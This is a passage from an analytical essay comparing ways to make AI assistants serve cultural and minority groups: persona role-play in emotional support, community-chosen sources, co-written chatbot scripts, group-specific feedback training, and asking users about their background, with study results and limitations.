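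However, Won and Hu didn't ask native speakers which advice they would give or prefer, so the language condition may make the advice more useful without making it more Korean. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so many may reflect Western assumptions about what counts as a problem.

The practical lesson is to let bilingual users write in whichever language they like, but that doesn't help a Black American or a wheelchair user who speaks only English.

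### Role-play in emotional support

Kind advice to someone in distress can still clash with their culture. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout et al., 2025) gives the example of telling someone to cut ties with their family for their own happiness, which may seem immoral where family duty matters a great deal. Urging someone to seek therapy may deepen their shame if their community stigmatises mental illness.

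Liu and colleagues collected 462 Reddit posts by people in distress from Arab, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. People from each culture marked the passages that showed its influence, such as a reference to strict parents or to a broken engagement. The researchers then had three small open models reply to the posts under five kinds of instruction:

- **Baseline:** answer as a Reddit user.
- **Role-play:** answer as someone from the poster's culture.
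- **Guidelines:** follow principles from an inventory that psychologists use to assess counsellors who work across cultures.
- **Annotations:** take account of the passages that people from the culture had marked.
- **Combination:** do all of the last three, with some of the guidelines removed.

Another model, o3-mini, rated the replies from 1 to 5. Its score for cultural awareness covered knowledge of the culture, understanding of the poster's social and political situation, and whether the reply placed the problem in its cultural context.

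| Instruction | Aya 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Role-play | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Annotations | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Combination | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Role-play with a one-line persona raised cultural awareness in all three models. In Llama it did better than either the guidelines or the annotations alone, although Liu and colleagues describe it as generally worse than both. Role-play didn't improve emotional support in any model, while the guidelines and the annotations each improved it in all three.

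The role-play instruction also told the model which culture the poster came from. Some of its benefit may have come from that information, which a developer could supply without asking the model to role-play.

People from each of the four cultures also compared the replies and chose the best instruction for each of the three models, once for emotional support and once for cultural awareness. Role-play alone won none of these 24 choices. For cultural awareness, the combination won eight of the 12 choices, and the annotations alone, which gave the model relevant information but no cultural persona, won the other four. These rankings are rough because each culture had only two judges.

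The study can't show whether the persona contributed to the combination's success, because no version combined guidelines and annotations without role-play. The most useful next experiment would add that version and recruit people who are actually seeking help, since this study measured readers' and a model's opinions of single replies.

Two psychologists judged the models' replies unlikely to add to the poster's distress 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for real Reddit replies. Not adding to distress is a low standard for a counsellor, and the psychologists worried that a model might miss signs of a clinical problem.

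### Sources and scripts

If information is what helps, members of a community can supply it by choosing books, newspapers and leaflets, which the developer then gets permission to use. The developer can train the model on these sources or have it search them before each answer. Searching makes mistakes easier to fix, because the answer can show which source a claim came from and the community can replace that source.

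The main costs are licences and keeping the collection up to date. The people who select the material decide what counts as the group's knowledge. Latimer's partners were a professor, universities and media companies, who may know more about Black history than about the problems of a tenant facing eviction. Dovi's question about a group's poorest members applies to the people who select the material as well as to politicians. No published trial appears to compare community-chosen sources with a persona.

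Members can also help write what the assistant says. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) set out to design a chatbot that would ask people about their sexual health and direct them to suitable services. In 2022 they surveyed 1,287 people in the UK, about 72 per cent of whom were not White, and interviewed 41 of them. Six people from ethnic minorities met seven times to review the analysis and refine the design.

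The interviewees wanted to know who had made the chatbot, what would happen to their data, and why it asked each question. They asked for plain language, translation, and a way to book an appointment. One wanted links to charities that support Black queer people, which a general answer might omit. Another objected to judging risk by ethnicity when sexual history is a much better indicator.

Nadarzynski and colleagues listed nine key features for the chatbot, and a matching ethnic identity isn't one of them. They didn't ask participants to choose between personas, so the omission doesn't show that people would reject one. But several interviewees liked not having to face anyone. One said that "talking to something that hasn't got a face might be a lot easier". Another said that sexually transmitted infections carry so much stigma in Colombia that someone there might prefer to speak to a machine.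 A Colombian persona could bring back the embarrassment that such a user wants to avoid.

Some participants thought a chatbot's lack of cultural awareness was a weakness, while others thought it made the service fair to everyone. The study predates the wide use of chatbots like ChatGPT, which may have changed what people expect of them.

Writing with community members takes months of meetings, and a fixed script can't answer questions its writers didn't foresee. But a script offers the best control over accuracy, because a clinician can check every sentence. Even without a fictional character, the difficulties of speaking for others remain, because the writers and the organisation that picks them decide for the group. The closest trial is the Ebony experiment, which gave women the same facts with and without a persona and found only a small and uncertain gain in trust.

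### Training on a group's feedback

To change a model's general behaviour, a developer can train it on people's preferences, as post-training often does, but recruit the raters from one group. The developer then tests the model on questions that weren't used in training.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports on separate models trained on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's feedback were 0.035 less toxic on the study's measure than those trained on men's. Models trained on White people's feedback scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black people's. Training for one of these qualities had no significant effect on the other.

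So the raters' group makes a measurable difference. But the lower score for emotional awareness doesn't mean that Black people's feedback made the model worse for Black users, who may prefer a different style from the one that scores well. To find out, researchers would have to let Black users try both models with their own questions.

This method needs many paid raters and a developer who can train the model. It can also flatten a group as personas do, if the answer that most disabled raters prefer becomes the standard one for all disabled users. The majority of raters decides, but only after the developer has chosen whom to recruit and what to ask them. The experiment compared feedback from different groups but didn't test it against a persona, so it doesn't show whether feedback or a persona would serve a group better.

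### Asking the user

An assistant can ask users about their background instead of making assumptions about their group. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24. The participants complained that chatbots treat parental pressure, immigration and stigma about mental health as a young person's individual problems. They designed opening questions about matters such as ethnicity and life at home because they didn't want the chatbot to guess their background.

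Some of their designs also gave the chatbot a therapeutic role familiar in their culture. A user can want both to describe themselves and to talk to a certain kind of character, and asking what character they want is as easy as asking them to describe themselves.

A good opening question would let the user say what matters to her, whether or not that includes her group. An assistant could ask, "Is there anything about your family, health or background that you'd like me to consider?" It should explain how it will use the answer and let her skip the question. An assistant that knew only that she was Vietnamese could not infer that she lives with her grandparents and can't talk freely at home, but if she says so, it can suggest support by text message.

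This method takes the user's time and reduces her privacy. Jeon and colleagues found that their participants rarely discussed the privacy risks of telling a chatbot so much. In the British survey, people of all ethnic groups were fairly comfortable giving a sexual health chatbot their demographic details. They were less comfortable giving identifying information such as a name, which an assistant seldom needs to give relevant advice.

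Explaining the same things repeatedly is tiring too. Michelle, who took part in the disability focus groups, kept rewriting her prompts after a chatbot produced captions full of slang that she thought would offend Black teenagers. "I shouldn't have to put in this much work," she said. Saving her answers would spare her some of this work, provided she can see and delete them. Stating an identity can also lead to a stereotyped answer, as the university recommendations showed, so the assistant still has to make sensible use of what users tell it.

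No trial appears to have compared asking users for cultural context with giving the assistant a persona. The study by Liu and colleagues suggests that asking could work, since it gave models annotations showing which parts of a post mattered culturally. People from the culture spent about ten minutes annotating each post, and others spent another five to seven minutes checking it. That is too slow for a live chatbot, but the user can often provide the same information herself.

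Users can't supply facts they don't know. A Black woman with diabetes can tell an assistant what she eats and which clinic she can reach, but if she has never heard that sickle cell trait can distort a blood test, the assistant has to warn her.
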